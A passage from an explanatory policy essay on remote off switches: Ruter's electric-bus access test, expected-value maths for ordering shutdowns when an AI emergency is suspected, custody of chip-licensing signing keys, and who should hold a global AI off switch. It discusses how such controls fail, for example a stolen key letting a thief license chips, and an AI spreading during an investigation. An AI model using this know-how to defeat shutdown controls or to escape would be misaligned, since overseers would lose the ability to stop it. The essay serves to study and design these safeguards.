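Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses in 2025 to see whether outsiders could reach their controls. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* found no such access on a three-year-old bus from VDL, a Dutch manufacturer. But Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, had remote access to its new bus for software updates and diagnostics, and could reach the battery and power supply controls. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

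Nobody stopped a bus this way, and Yutong couldn't drive one remotely. In an Associated Press report in Newsday, the Danish operator Movia said the Norwegian advisers saw the problem in all vehicles with such electronics, whichever country made them. Yutong told The Guardian that it follows local laws and uses the data only for maintenance and improvements. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, in the trade publication Nahverkehrspraxis, criticized the test, partly because the older VDL bus had no online functions to compare.

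The test still shows how many vehicles one supplier's connection can reach. Newsday puts Ruter's Yutong fleet at over 100 buses, while Nahverkehrspraxis cites a Norwegian newspaper's figure of around 300. Nahverkehrspraxis also reports over 400 buses from Chinese brands in Norway, about 220 in Denmark and almost 900 in Britain. In solar power, the European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents Chinese manufacturers' competitors, estimates that inverters made in China serve over 200 gigawatts of Europe's capacity. A Reuters article republished by TechCentral reports that, according to experts, control of only 3 or 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption.

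Ruter is now building firewalls and delaying incoming signals so that it can inspect them before they reach a bus. Inspecting signals is sensible for an operator that distrusts its supplier, but the delay would also hold up a legitimate order to stop a dangerous machine. Owners who fear a remote switch will try to isolate their equipment from it, and a switch that relies on a stop signal will then fail when somebody needs it.

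### False alarms and missed alarms

Even a reliable switch needs somebody to decide when to use it. Shutting down has a cost whether or not the alarm is real, and it helps only if the emergency is real and the shutdown works. On average, ordering one is worthwhile if:

probability the alarm is real × chance the shutdown works × harm prevented > cost of the shutdown

The numbers in the following example are purely illustrative. Suppose a real emergency would cause $100 billion of harm if nobody stopped it.

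| Response | Cost | Chance that it works | Worth ordering if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one data center for a day | $10 million | 50% | 0.02% |
| Stop a country's AI chips for a day | $5 billion | 80% | About 6% |
| Black out a region for a week | $50 billion | 20% | Never |

The blackout would not be worthwhile even if officials were certain, because it would cost $50 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm on average.

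Suppose that a real emergency begins on one day in 10,000, and that monitors detect nine out of ten emergencies but also raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days there would be about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so an alarm would have about an 8% chance of being real. That chance would easily justify pausing a data center and would narrowly justify stopping the whole country's chips. If false alarms came ten times as often, the chance would fall below 1%, which would justify only pausing the data center.

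Officials could therefore pause the suspected site first and investigate before ordering a wider shutdown. OpenAI's procedure for its own agents follows similar logic. Waiting works less well if the AI could spread during the investigation.

The result depends heavily on how much harm people expect. If the emergency would cost $10 trillion, the blackout is worth ordering once the emergency is 2.5% likely. Someone who fears human extinction would expect even more harm and could justify almost any shutdown on very weak evidence. This explains much of the disagreement between researchers who want a global off switch and companies that worry about interruptions, and better monitoring alone won't resolve it.

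Estimates of the shutdown's cost should include the time it takes to restart. A one-day stop could easily turn into a week of disruption, as happened to Delta's passengers. After repeated false alarms, staff may also start ignoring alarms or looking for ways to exempt their own systems.

### Looking after the signing keys

In Petrie's analysis, an attacker who stole the private key that signs chip licenses would defeat the off switch completely. If the attacker instead destroyed every copy of the key, no chip could get a new license, and all of them would stop permanently once their current licenses ran out.

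Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different places so that a fire or an attack can't destroy them all, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal. Petrie would therefore keep keys in hardware security modules, which are sealed devices that sign messages without revealing the key. An intruder who briefly gained control of such a device could misuse it only until somebody noticed, whereas a copied key would remain useful for years.

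Shared custody reduces both risks. Suppose, as an illustration, that chips need signatures from three of five bodies and that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing each key in a given year. The chance that thieves get at least three is:

10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0012

If five bodies each hold one key to a remote switch, three keys are needed to use it, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least three are stolen is about 0.12%. The same calculation applies to accidental loss, because the switch also stops working when three keys are gone. But the calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If all five bodies bought the same model of security module, one flaw could expose every key. Each body would also have to store its backups separately from the others', or a single burglary might yield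 three keys.

Petrie's main design fixes the public key in the circuit, so a chip would keep accepting a thief's licenses for as long as it worked. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. If 16 million accelerators were divided into 20 equal batches, a thief with one stolen key could license 800,000 of them. That many H100s could hold more than 44,000 copies of Kimi K3's weights.

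The grace period, the time a chip can keep running after it loses contact, should be longer than a typical repair. The few days that Petrie suggests would probably have been enough for the central part of Viasat's network, which the company fully stabilized within several days, but not for Enercon's wind farms, where damaged equipment on site kept many connections down for weeks. Data centers would therefore need a backup way to receive licenses, and staff would have to practice using it.

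### Who should hold the switch?

A company that runs its own AI can act fastest because it has the logs and the staff, and doesn't need a court or a foreign government to agree. But stopping a profitable product costs it money, so it may wait too long. A chip manufacturer with power over its customers' machines might shut them down too readily. Deye's authorization check shows how a safety mechanism can also enforce a company's sales territories. DW describes lawsuits accusing John Deere of monopolizing repairs, and some critics fear that manufacturers could disable a vehicle for any reason.

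A government has a better claim to decide on behalf of the public, and courts and legislators can hold it to account. A government can also compel a company that refuses to act, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow. However, officials could use the power against political opponents or to pressure another country. National rules can also be short-lived. Ansari notes that a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Chips can stay in use for five years or more, so the people who later control a switch may have very different aims from those who approved it.

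Dividing control among several states would make such abuse harder. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and an agreement on secure chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits on computing, offline licenses and registers of chips. Both are still proposals and depend on unfinished technology. Rival states might also disagree about whether an emergency was real, especially if the dangerous AI belonged to one of them.

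Other countries may refuse to accept a switch that the United States controls, and recent American policy gives them a good argument. In July 2026 the American telecommunications regulator added foreign-made mobile robots and connected power inverters to its Covered List, which prevents new models from getting the approval they need for sale. FCC (2026) applies the restriction "regardless of the nationality of origin", so it covers allies as well as China. Cooley (2026) reports that the robot listing followed a finding of supply chain and cybersecurity risks to critical infrastructure, and that the regulator narrowed its definition of inverters in August. A government that restricts the sale of an ally's robots for these reasons can hardly expect that ally to welcome chips that Americans can turn off. Russia's experience with the harvesters would strengthen the objection, because governments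 that don't support Ukraine may have seen foreign machinery failing in a war rather than a foiled theft.

Countries sometimes accept this kind of dependence when the equipment is cheap, as Europe did with Chinese inverters, but they would probably resist it more once somebody had announced that the switch existed. One compromise would give each buyer's government a share in the signing keys for the chips it imports. For example, a German data center's chips might need approval from any two of Germany, the United States and an international body. Germany and the international body could then keep the chips running if the United States tried to stop them for political reasons, but they could also keep a dangerous AI running after the United States had asked them to stop it.
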